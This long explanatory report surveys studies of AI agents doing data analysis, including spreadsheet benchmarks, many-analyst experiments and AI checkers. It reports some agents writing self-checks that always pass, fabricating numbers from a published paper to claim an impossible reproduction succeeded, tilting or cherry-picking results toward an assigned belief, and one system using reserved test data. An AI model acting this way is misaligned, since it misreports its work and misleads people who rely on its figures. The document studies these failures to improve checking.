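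The agents' own checks were often useless. In one workbook, an agent forecast each figure as the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. In dozens of other workbooks, the overall status could read "OK" even when some of the checks behind it had broken.

### Consistency on easy questions

Poeltl and colleagues recorded one attempt per task, as most benchmarks do, but a single attempt can hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions.

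Arithmetic explains much of the drop. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries will succeed on all four about 89% of the time. The lower figure still matters more to an office that asks a model for similar calculations every month and needs all of them to be right.

The exam includes tasks such as counting coffee mugs in a picture, so the 86% figure doesn't measure accuracy in data analysis. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions partly because a failure would be surprising. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a reason for caution when a model has to read numbers from a chart or a scanned page instead of a data file.

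### Scattered slips and repeated mistakes

Thorne and Collins expect AI to reduce typing and transcription slips but to introduce mistakes that repeat throughout a spreadsheet. Suppose a person types 1,000 entries, with a 2% chance of getting each one wrong. About 20 will be wrong, and some of the errors may cancel out in the total. Now suppose a model writes one formula for all 1,000 rows, with a 2% chance that the formula is wrong. The expected number of wrong rows is still 20, but usually none will be wrong and occasionally all 1,000 will be.

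The two patterns need different checks. Recalculating ten random rows by hand will expose a formula that is wrong in every row, but it has only an 18% chance of finding one of the scattered slips. Comparing each row with its neighbours will find an isolated typing slip but miss a mistake repeated in every row.

People also copy wrong formulas, and each mistake affects an average of ten cells, so the difference between people and models is one of degree. Nobody has measured the size of that difference. Thorne and Collins present their view as a prediction, and Poeltl and colleagues compare stronger agents with weaker ones, not with people.

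Several agents can also make the same mistake. In one of Poeltl and colleagues' tasks, agents had to model a company's daily finances over ten years and answer 130 questions. Seven of them gave the balance of an account, 933.6 million, when the question asked for its cash-flow movement, 26.4 million. A manager who compared two of those answers would have found that they agreed and might have taken this as confirmation.

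### Whether models make more errors than people

These studies do not show whether models err more or less often than people. The human figures mostly count wrong cells, while the main benchmark scores count entirely correct workbooks. Poeltl and colleagues report no human score. For *SpreadsheetBench 2*, two experts solved each task independently, but its creators revised tasks until the solutions agreed, so the process checked the tasks and did not measure the experts' error rate.

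Comparing the agent's 59% success rate directly with a human error rate of 2% per formula can be misleading. A person who made independent errors at that rate would complete a 100-formula spreadsheet without a mistake only 13% of the time. By this rough conversion, the agent looks better, even though its tasks were probably harder than the exercises in most laboratory studies.

However, the conversion is unfair to people, because many wrong formulas never affect an important result and a professional would normally review a workbook before handing it over. It may also overstate the agents' performance, because Poeltl and colleagues removed the ambiguities they found in their instructions, and a manager's request is unlikely to be as clear. A fair test would give the same tasks to professionals and current agents, let both review their work, and grade them the same way.

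Agents in the benchmark finished far sooner than Poeltl and colleagues estimate a person would. If an agent completes a 33-hour job in an hour or two, an organisation could spend a full working day recomputing the main figures and still save most of those 33 hours.

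## Experiments in which models analyse the same data and reach different answers

Two analytic choices, which years to exclude and how to weight the data, distorted the 2010 figure far more than the coding error did. Researchers study such choices by giving many analysts the same dataset and question, having them work separately, and comparing their answers. Because the data are the same, any differences come from the analysts' choices.

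Human teams disagree widely when they analyse the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* describes a project published in 2018 in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In a later project, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Such projects are rare because they take a lot of work. AI agents can repeat them in a day or two, and researchers can vary the agents' instructions while holding everything else constant.

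### Opposite beliefs and opposite conclusions

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Jiacheng Miao, Jonathan Pritchard and James Zou tested whether telling an agent what to believe changes its results. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree: how immigration changes support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influences body weight. For each question they wrote two short statements of opposing belief and gave each statement to 20 agents, 160 in all. Agents working on the same question had the same data, the same model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Nobody told them to reach a particular result.

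In each of ten rounds, each agent fitted ten specifications, each a combination of data, measures and statistical method. It could see all its earlier results. After 100 specifications, it picked one to report. The analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results. The immigration results could be compared with those of 42 human research teams whose views were known. Each team estimated how much support for welfare changed when the immigrant share rose by one percentage point, and the estimates of teams for and against immigration differed by an average of 2.8 points. The gap between the agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human one. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship from the data, and the two groups of agents still differed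 by 0.8 points.

The assigned beliefs had an even larger effect on how certain the results looked. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction usually count as significant. The average gap in Z-statistics between the two sides was 5.7 among agents, but only 0.6 among human teams.

Most of the reports passed review. After an AI agent had repaired faults in the statistical tests, an AI reviewer built on another company's model judged 137 of the 160 reports (86%) free of major methodological errors. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed a sample of 40 reports, and 31 of these (78%) were passed by a majority of their three reviewers.

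These figures show that reviewers seldom objected, but that does not mean the analyses were sound. The reviewers saw a structured summary of each method but not the code or data, and the human reviewers often disagreed with one another. The AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on 28 of the 40 reports (70%). Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would agree about as often.

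### How the gap grew

The agents logged every specification, so Miao and colleagues could trace where the two sides diverged. In the first round, the two sides had almost identical average results. The gap widened during what the paper calls exploration, when the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again at selection, when each agent chose the one specification it would report.

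In one example, two agents obtained nearly the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The agent assigned an anti-immigration belief recorded it as a sign that immigration lowers support for welfare. The agent assigned a pro-immigration belief attributed it to other differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Adjusting for such differences is reasonable, but only the agent whose belief conflicted with the estimate questioned it.

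The measure of immigration mattered most. Specifications that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative results, and those that used new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents used new arrivals more often. Given one positive and one negative result, a statistical model using only the specification choices could identify the positive one 92% of the time.

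### The m-value

A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the reported one, assuming that the analyst would always have used the same method. It therefore reveals nothing about other methods the analyst could have used. Miao and colleagues propose a companion figure, the m-value (short for "multiverse value"), which keeps the data fixed and varies the method. For a reported result *t*,

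*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of acceptable analyses with a result of *t* or lower) and (share with a result of *t* or higher)

Suppose a ministry reports that a training scheme raised employment by four percentage points, and agents then produce 1,000 acceptable analyses of the same data. If only 15 of them give four points or more, the smaller share is 1.5% and *m* is 0.03, so the ministry's estimate is at the edge of what the data can support. If 400 do, *m* is 0.8 and the estimate is unremarkable.

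For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues added a third group of agents with no assigned belief and collected over 6,000 specifications for about $100. Of these, 4,392 passed review, and 71% of those gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so a reader relying on one report's confidence interval would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

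Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 results from the human teams. If those results had been random draws from the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues interpret the excess as consistent with selective reporting.

Another possible explanation is that people use methods the agents did not try. About a fifth of the human results came from types of statistical model that the agents never used, and the agents were told to vary seven preset kinds of choice. Such lists can leave out a lot. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, where agents had more freedom, about a third of 1,120 recorded items did not fit the researchers' prepared categories.

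A small m-value is therefore a good reason to ask an analyst why they chose an unusual method, but it does not prove that they picked it for its result. The result can be wrong even when the m-value is large, because thousands of analyses can share one faulty input, such as a boom recorded in the wrong year.

### Different answers to identical instructions

Models can also disagree when nobody has assigned them a belief. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, used 12 yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Each model had to write code to combine the files, find people reappointed to the same post, calculate each organisation's yearly reappointment rate and test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander described the steps much as a manager might describe them to a junior analyst. They tried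 six models, two ways of giving the instructions and four settings for temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

Identical settings often gave different results, even at a temperature of zero. The estimated relationship varied in size and could be positive or negative. In most attempts it was not statistically significant, but a few could have led a reader to conclude that it was.

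The differences began while the models were preparing the data. Some left out files. Others handled missing organisation names differently or sorted the records in a different order, so a different appointment could count as a person's first. Cui and Alexander tested a single task, and the models wrote their code without seeing its output. An agent that can inspect its results and try again might do better.

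### An undefined word in the question

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for a large American stock-market fund and asked them six questions, including whether daily trading volume had changed. Of the agents, 100 used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used Claude Opus 4.6. Gao and Xiao kept the agents isolated from one another because agents in trial runs had looked at each other's output.

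To measure trading volume, 90 agents used the dollars traded and typically found growth of 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and typically found a decline of 4.6% a year. Both answers can be right because the fund's price roughly doubled over the decade, so fewer shares could change hands for more money. Agents within each group hardly differed, and the choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the estimates.

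The instructions did define some measures, such as the gap between the best buying and selling prices. All 150 agents found that this gap had narrowed, and half put the decline between 6.2% and 6.6% a year. The agents disagreed about volume because the question did not define it, so more capable models would not necessarily agree.

Agents built on the same model also tended to choose the same method. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one standard statistic and every Opus agent used another. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), a follow-up published in November, gave the same task to 35 agents based on OpenAI's Codex models, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. A company that used only those agents would have seen almost all of them agree that volume was falling, and might never have learned that dollar volume was rising.

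### Why agents converged

In a second stage, each of the 150 agents received written criticism from two AI reviewers and revised its report. Many made large changes, and 42% switched to a different measure, but the spread of their answers hardly changed. In a third stage, every agent saw the five reports the AI reviewers had rated highest. The spread among agents using the same measure then often shrank by 80–99%.

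Much of this convergence was imitation. On the question of price impact, or how far trades move the price, four of the five exemplar reports used the same measure, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used one alternative switched to the exemplars' measure. Agreement on that measure rose from 56% to 99%, although no new evidence about price impact had appeared. The AI reviewers had picked the exemplars, so the reviewers' preferences may have spread to all the agents.

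Two of the five exemplar reports measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. If each agent had copied one of the five reports at random, about 60 would have kept it. The agents seem to have taken the exemplars as a reason to change, whichever measure they had first used.

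In their November paper, Gao and Xiao describe this kind of convergence as "agreement on whom to copy rather than on what is correct".

### Leading instructions

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Martin Bertran, Riccardo Fogliato and Steven Wu tested the effect of the request's wording. They used the data on football referees, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and American election surveys on television news and political views. They gave four models five kinds of instruction. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, and one described it as implausible. The fourth was to look for supporting analyses within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged a search for a favourable result.

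An AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and accepted 3,303, or 67%. The accepted runs still produced different results, and on the question about television news even the direction of the effect varied. The share of runs in which the model declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most insistent instruction than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most insistent instruction and 23% under the neutral one. These rejections reduced the effect of the wording but did not remove it.

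*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, which uses the same immigration data as Miao and colleagues, provides stronger counter-evidence. Meysam Alizadeh's team ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each, with an opening statement that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, slightly away from the stated belief. Verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from two to five out of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, changes small enough to be due to chance.

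The two experiments differ in ways that may explain the conflict:

- Miao and colleagues made each agent try 100 specifications and report one, which gave the belief many opportunities to affect the outcome. Alizadeh's team let the agents decide how many to run, then averaged them all, so the estimates do not reflect any final selection.
- Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs. Alizadeh's team compared one belief with none, which would probably produce a smaller gap.
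- Alizadeh's team used newer models.

An opinion mentioned in passing may thus matter little in an ordinary request but more when an agent searches at length and reports one result.

An explicit request for confirmation had a much larger effect on Claude Code than on Codex. When Alizadeh's team told both agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from 15% to 25% of 20 runs, while Claude Code's rose from 10% to 90%, as mentioned earlier. The team attributes Claude Code's change to missing decision rules, since fewer of its plans stated in advance what would count as support. This cannot be the whole explanation, because 12 of the 20 plans had no such rule and 18 runs declared support, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have declared support.

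A similar instruction can push an agent towards a published result. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked the same two kinds of agent to rerun the code behind published papers. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing. When the agents could not see the papers, they correctly reported every time that these tasks were impossible.

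| What the agent received | Claude Code correct on impossible tasks | Codex correct on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 100% | 100% |
| Published paper added | 63% | 90% |
| Paper and an instruction to match its results | 70% | 60% |

When the agents were wrong, they had typically filled in missing numbers with ones based on the paper. Seeing the published answer made Claude Code's results worse, and the instruction had no additional effect. For Codex, the instruction seems to have mattered more. The percentages are rough because there were only ten tasks, each run three times.

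### The cost of running every version

In their November paper, Gao and Xiao divided the work among four agents instead of using a crowd of them. The first lists the analytic choices that a published paper's data allow. The second rejects those it considers indefensible and sets the significance test before any results exist. The third writes a script that runs the selected combinations, and the fourth reviews the code.

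They applied this system to ten papers from a management journal and obtained 1,755 estimates. For each paper, they counted how many versions of the analysis gave a significant result in the published direction. The share was zero in two papers and reached 78% for one result in another. The direction of the effect was usually more robust than its significance. The papers did not mention most of the choices that could overturn their conclusions, just as Reinhart and Rogoff's 2010 paper did not mention the years it excluded. Five papers included claims of robustness that their own data did not support.

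The ten papers were not a random sample. Gao and Xiao keep them anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the verdicts, several of which depended on the significance test that the second agent picked. The system also made mistakes, including five that the code reviewer found serious enough to make results untrustworthy until they were fixed.

| Task for the AI system | Typical cost | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
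| Try 100 specifications and report one (*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*) | $1.68 | 15 minutes |
| Answer six questions from 66 gigabytes of trading data (Gao and Xiao) | $3.17 | 53 minutes |
| List and run the alternatives to a published analysis (Gao and Xiao) | $56 | 3.2 hours |

Gao and Xiao modelled their trading experiment on a project in which 164 human teams did about 27 person-years of work. They estimate that this work would cost about $2.7 million in salaries, whereas all three stages of their own experiment cost $1,558. At $1.68 each, 100 analyses would cost an office $168, and it could then publish the full range of answers or only the one it preferred.

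### What a log can reveal

An agent's search is easier to audit than a person's because software can record every attempt. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a simple setup for this. The agent may edit only one script, a locked program scores each version, and a log keeps every attempt, including the failures.

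Shin used this arrangement in three separate searches for a better way to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. The agents made 661 attempts. On data up to 2016, the only data available during the searches, the three winning methods had errors 14%, 49% and 19% smaller than a simple average of the forecasts. Shin tested them on figures for 2017–2025, which he added only after the searches ended. Two methods still beat the simple average, by 5% and 19%, but the other did 9% worse.

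The log showed how each search had reached its result, including a change of approach that the final scores alone would not have revealed. The instructions limited the agents to tuning one particular method, without combining it with others, but also encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. As improvements became harder to find, the agents moved from tuning the method to inventing new ones.

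A similar log for the 2010 study could have shown when New Zealand's early post-war years dropped out of the calculation, an omission that Reinhart and Rogoff later explained in three different ways. But each log covers only one search, so an analyst could run ten and hand over the log of the one that gave the preferred answer.

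## Experiments on who catches the errors: readers, research teams and AI checkers

A log of every attempt, or a full set of alternative results, helps only if somebody notices the errors in it. Researchers can test this by giving checkers an analysis with known errors, either planted or already there, and counting how many they find.

### Readers who see only the answer

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, ran two experiments, each with 90 people whose work involves data analysis. Participants rated the accuracy of ten chatbot statements about visitors to an online shop, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). In the second experiment, the researchers made four of the ten statements wrong. Two misreported a correct calculation, for example by turning a ratio of 1,844 into "over 2,000". The other two relied on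 a calculation with a missing step, so that a figure for visitors aged 45–70 actually covered all ages. That mistake resembles the 2010 coding error, except that it included too much data instead of too little.

| What participants saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| The statement alone | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| The statement and the program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
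| The statement and a plain list of steps, with any contradiction marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones as fairly accurate. Much like a minister reading a briefing, they had nothing to check the statements against. Seeing the code made people more doubtful about the wrong statements, but the average rating fell only to neutral.

The red markings worked far better, but Law and colleagues had put them on every wrong statement themselves. The result shows that people believe a correct warning, which is easier than finding an error. A real checking program would miss some errors and present them in the same format that raised participants' confidence in the correct statements. The experiment did not test how people react to these missed errors.

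In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave readers more reason to be suspicious. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals a model's written account of eight analyses of a television maker's sales. Each task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Virk and Liu had checked that each account described the code accurately, so a careful reader could find the flaws in the analyses. Participants did not consistently catch any of these flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision.

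In one task, the model had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In a follow-up with new participants, eight of nine noticed when the account was a list of separate steps, but only four of nine did when the list also suggested alternatives to each step. These groups are tiny and the model, Llama 3.1, is old, but its age matters less because the experiment tested the readers.

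Participants noticed faulty logic more often than missing elements. Most did not object when an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although their effect on sales is well known in marketing. The 2010 paper also had a missing element, since it excluded New Zealand's early post-war years without disclosing it, and its readers had much less information to help them notice the omission.

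Neither experiment tested officials or accountants, but one anecdote suggests that expertise may not help as much as one would hope. *Hallucinations in AI Analytics*, a blog post by one of four chart specialists who host an online programme, describes a dashboard that another host built with Claude Code. Its headline gave 2008 as the year when the surplus of workers over retirees peaked, but the chart directly below showed the peak in 2001. All four hosts discussed and admired the dashboard on air without noticing the contradiction. A listener's question later led them to a separate subtraction error in the same headline, but they still missed the wrong year until one of them wrote about the episode.

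For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 Americans, and many reported checking AI output, for example by comparing it with other sources online. That method works for the date of a battle, but not for a number that a model has just calculated from a council's payroll, because the number exists nowhere else.

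### Research teams with the data and code

Checkers who have the original files can do more. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team received a published social-science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to rerun selected results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks.

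Human-only teams worked without AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, data or code themselves. ChatGPT ran on the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o available at the time, so the results for the AI-led teams are weak evidence of what an agent can do now.

| Result | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
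|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time taken to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error was one that could in theory affect the paper's claims. Human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as AI-assisted teams, a statistically significant difference. But the human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata did much better than every other group, so the advantage may not be general. Participants also knew whether they had AI, and those without it may have tried harder.

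Brodeur and colleagues also measured what share of the errors already known to be in the papers each team missed. AI-assisted teams missed about four percentage points more than human-only teams, with a confidence interval from five points fewer to 14 points more. The trial is good evidence that ChatGPT did not help people find errors in 2024, but weaker evidence that it made them worse at finding them.

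The most worrying result is that teams across all groups missed about 85% of the known errors on average. The differences between the groups imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78%, even though nearly all of them had reproduced the published results. Running code is a different task from finding its errors, so a ministry that checked only whether the code returned the published numbers would have approved most of these papers with their errors intact, as it would have approved Reinhart and Rogoff's workbook.

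### Agents that rerun published analyses

AI agents have become much better at running other people's code. Alizadeh and colleagues tested two agents on 221 results from 54 social-science papers. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the results right and reproduced every tested result in 78.0% of the papers. For Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. Newer models have since replaced both.

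It is tempting to set 93.4% beside the 37% of the AI-led teams, or even beside the 94% of the human-only ones, but the tests were too different:

- Alizadeh and colleagues counted individual results and papers. Brodeur and colleagues counted teams, each working on a few selected results.
- The agents worked directly in a folder of files, where they could install software and repair scripts. The AI-led teams had to pass files and messages to a chatbot.
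- The papers were different, and Alizadeh and colleagues had no human group working on theirs.

Both projects also used results that people had already reproduced. Alizadeh and colleagues dropped papers whose code did not produce at least two of the published tables or figures, and kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs. The 93.4% is therefore the agent's success rate on results known to be reproducible. An agent would probably do worse on an ordinary folder of half-documented government files.

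The benchmark did include ten results that nobody could reproduce because data or code were missing. These results matter most for judging a checker's independence. As the previous section described, Claude Code's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 63.3% when it could also read the paper.

Over the whole benchmark, however, access to the paper raised Claude Code's accuracy slightly, from 93.4% to 94.5%. Someone looking only at the overall score would have concluded that the agent should always see the paper.

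Herndon's repeated failure to match the published averages was the most useful clue in the 2010 case. An agent that inserted the published −0.1% when it couldn't reproduce it would have reported success and hidden that clue, and nobody would have had a reason to ask for the spreadsheet.

Showing agents a paper's name may be enough to compromise a test. Alizadeh and colleagues also ran the agents on 28 social-science papers from an older benchmark, CORE-Bench, which leaves titles and authors visible. Both agents got everything right, but when the researchers removed the names, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. The agents may have been recalling or looking up published answers, though Codex also left more tasks unfinished without the names, which suggests that lost information contributed to the drop.

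In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) tested whether AI can repair analyses that no longer run. They made 130 broken versions of five studies. Some had a wrong file path or a missing software package, and others lacked whole blocks of the analysis. Models that received the script and its error messages repaired 31–79% of them, depending on the difficulty and how much background they had. Agents that could open the files and rerun the code repaired 69–96%.

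This work is useful because broken code prevents any other check. But a repair counted as successful only if it reproduced the original output. The 2010 workbook opened, calculated and displayed a believable number, so a repair agent would have had nothing to fix.

Systems that judge reproducibility face a design problem, because at some point they have to compare their results with the paper. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PaperRepro*, give the two jobs to different agents: one runs the code and saves the results, and another scores them against the published ones. On an existing benchmark, the system's scores agreed with the reference scores 21.9% more often than the best earlier system's, in relative terms. But Zhang and colleagues separated the jobs mainly to keep long logs from confusing the scoring, and the agent that runs the code can still consult the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues'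 result suggests that it should not be able to. (Zhang and colleagues also found mistakes in the benchmark's own reference scores and had to correct them.)

### Rebuilding a result without the code

An agent that rebuilds the analysis from the written method is less likely to repeat a mistake in the original code. When Kohler and colleagues tested this approach, the best agents matched the direction of the original effects in 85–91% of cases, but always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time.

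Matching the size of the effects is harder. Over 80% of the best agent's rebuilt estimates fell within the original's 95% confidence interval. This is close enough to confirm a general finding, but a mistake that moved an estimate by one standard error would go unnoticed. Kohler and colleagues graded whole papers on how closely the numbers matched, and the best system earned the top grade on only about a fifth of them.

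Many mismatches arose because the papers left out details. In one dataset the code for Democrats was 200, but the paper did not say so. One agent guessed 100 and another guessed 200, and only the second came close to the published numbers. Neither result shows whether the original analysis was right.

The same agent can also produce different results on different runs. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the whole exercise on 20 papers, 25% to 32% of paired estimates from different runs differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. One failed recomputation is therefore weak evidence of an error in the original. Several failures that all produce the same different number would be much stronger evidence. A match is also much stronger evidence, in this case that the original is correct, if the agent could not see the answer.

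### An automatic checker on the 2010 spreadsheet

Some checkers need neither a language model nor a description of the method. ExceLint, an Excel add-on (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018), looks for formulas that do not fit their surroundings. It converts each formula into a pattern of relative positions, such as "the 20 cells above this one". Neighbouring formulas in a table usually have the same pattern, so they form rectangles. ExceLint flags a small group of formulas if changing them to match their neighbours would simplify the layout.

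Barowy and colleagues ran ExceLint on Reinhart and Rogoff's workbook, and it found the short formula range in both places where it occurs. In the summary table for the years since 1790, four formulas that counted country-years covered all 20 countries, but the 16 averages beside them stopped five rows short. ExceLint detected the inconsistency but flagged the four correct formulas, because it treats the smaller group as the error.

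Barowy and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since anyone who looks at both groups can see which is right. That is true if a person looks, but a program that applied the suggested correction automatically would have shortened the four good formulas to match the 16 bad ones, leaving the table consistently wrong. If the counting formulas had stopped at the same row to begin with, there would have been no inconsistency.

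ExceLint also raises many false alarms. In 70 other workbooks, 89 of its 312 flags (29%) were correct. Barowy and colleagues report a higher average precision, 64%, because they average by workbook and many workbooks had no flags and no errors. The typical analysis takes five seconds, so a few false alarms are acceptable.

If the tool had existed in 2010, five seconds and a careful look would have been enough to fix the formula. The missing years and the country weighting would have remained, because a tool that compares neighbouring formulas doesn't flag a method applied consistently.

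### AI reviewers and planted errors

Language models can read the text as well as the formulas, so they might catch a wider range of errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and the systems together found 93.

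All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Virk and Liu's human readers had the same weakness. This matters because undisclosed choices did most of the damage in 2010. A reviewer with only the text would have to suspect that some years were missing from the calculation when nothing in the text suggested it.

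Results also depend on how obvious the errors are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, including wrong numbers, faulty mathematics and bad citations. The strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtle errors. The weakest missed most errors even when they were blatant, so the value of an AI check depends heavily on which system did it.

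A detection rate alone can make a checker look better than it is, because a system that flagged every sentence would find every error. Litvak did not measure false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a way to test an AI checker on published research for both false alarms and missed errors. People verify the problems the checker reports in a sample of 60 real papers to see how many are justified, and 90 mistakes planted in altered papers show how many it misses. An office that wants to rely on a checker needs both numbers. Even if it catches most errors, staff will soon stop reading its warnings if most of them are false.

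A checker does better when it can see how the work was done. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves every query, script and result. They also built an "audit agent" that can search these records and rerun parts of the analysis. When they inserted errors into the system's claims, the audit agent scored 96.5% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. People who could question the audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as people who reviewed the work by hand.

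Part of that advantage probably came from the records, since the people working by hand had only the paper and the code. The inserted errors also suited the method, because an altered claim will contradict the saved results, whereas a questionable choice that the system made at the start and reported accurately would not. In the experiment with opposed beliefs about immigration and other topics, reviewers passed most of the reports on both sides.

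Still, the audit agent also found a serious fault that nobody had planted. In one project, the research system had gained access to data reserved for the final test, which would have made its model look better than it was. Queen and colleagues used the records to find the round where this happened, went back to an earlier version and repeated the work.

### When one model checks another

A second checker adds most when it misses different errors from the first. Suppose the first catches 71 out of 100 errors, as Litvak's best system did. Adding an equally good checker would leave only about eight errors uncaught if its misses were unrelated to the first one's, but 29 if it missed exactly the same errors. Litvak found that the systems' misses were only partly related, which is why combining them raised the number caught from 71 to 93.

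That is encouraging for people who use several AI reviewers, but it does not show whether a model can check work that a similar model wrote. Litvak chose the errors he planted. A model's own mistakes come from its training, and another copy has the same training, so the copy may miss those mistakes.

Models can make the same mistake, like the seven agents that confused an account's balance with its cash flow. They can also tend to choose the same method. Almost all of Gao and Xiao's Codex agents measured trading volume in shares, so another Codex agent reviewing one of their reports would probably not have objected to the measure.

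Kohler and colleagues used a model to determine what caused each mismatch between an agent's numbers and a paper's. Human auditors agreed that 49 of 53 mismatches were meaningful, but confirmed the model's explanation for only 33 of the 49. When Claude did the same job, the share of errors attributed to the agents changed. The model was fairly good at noticing mismatches but much less reliable at explaining them, so anyone acting on the result still needs to check the cause.

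No one has yet measured how often a model misses its own kind of mistake in ordinary data analysis, compared with a different model or a person. Researchers could easily test this by collecting errors that models made without being prompted to make them, then giving those errors to each type of checker. Until someone does this, agreement between copies of one model should count for less than agreement between different models, and both should count for less than a recomputation by someone who has the source data and has not seen the answer.

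### Why a proof is easier to check than a growth rate

Mathematicians can get around this problem with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed rules. Many proofs written by AI can be put in a form that such a program can check. It then doesn't matter how the model found the proof, how often it failed first or whether it tends to make mistakes, because the program checks the steps without relying on the model. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

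Parts of a data analysis can be tested in a similar way. A short test could check that every average in a workbook includes all 20 countries, and the 2010 spreadsheet would have failed it. Software can also check that a total equals the sum of its parts, which would have exposed the A$399 million figure in Western Australia.

Such tests cannot check most of an empirical result. A program can verify that seven growth rates average −0.1%, but logic alone cannot establish whether New Zealand's economy grew or shrank in 1951. The answer has to come from historical records, and somebody has to have copied them into the right year.

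## Rules that require recomputation, and a procedure tried on the 2010 figure

None of the main rules on economic research, official analysis or bank models requires anyone to recompute a result independently before people act on it. The strictest requires someone to rerun the original analysis, and the others require only review or disclosure.

| Work the rule covers | Strongest check required | AI-produced work |
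|---|---|---|
| Articles in American Economic Association journals | Disclosure of data and code, then a rerun | Covered like any other work |
| Analysis for the British government | Review by someone other than the analyst | Covered, with extra advice on AI |
| Influential information published by US federal agencies | Disclosure of data and methods | Covered like any other work |
| Language models bought by US federal agencies | Information from the vendor | Covers the product, but not the analyses people make with it |
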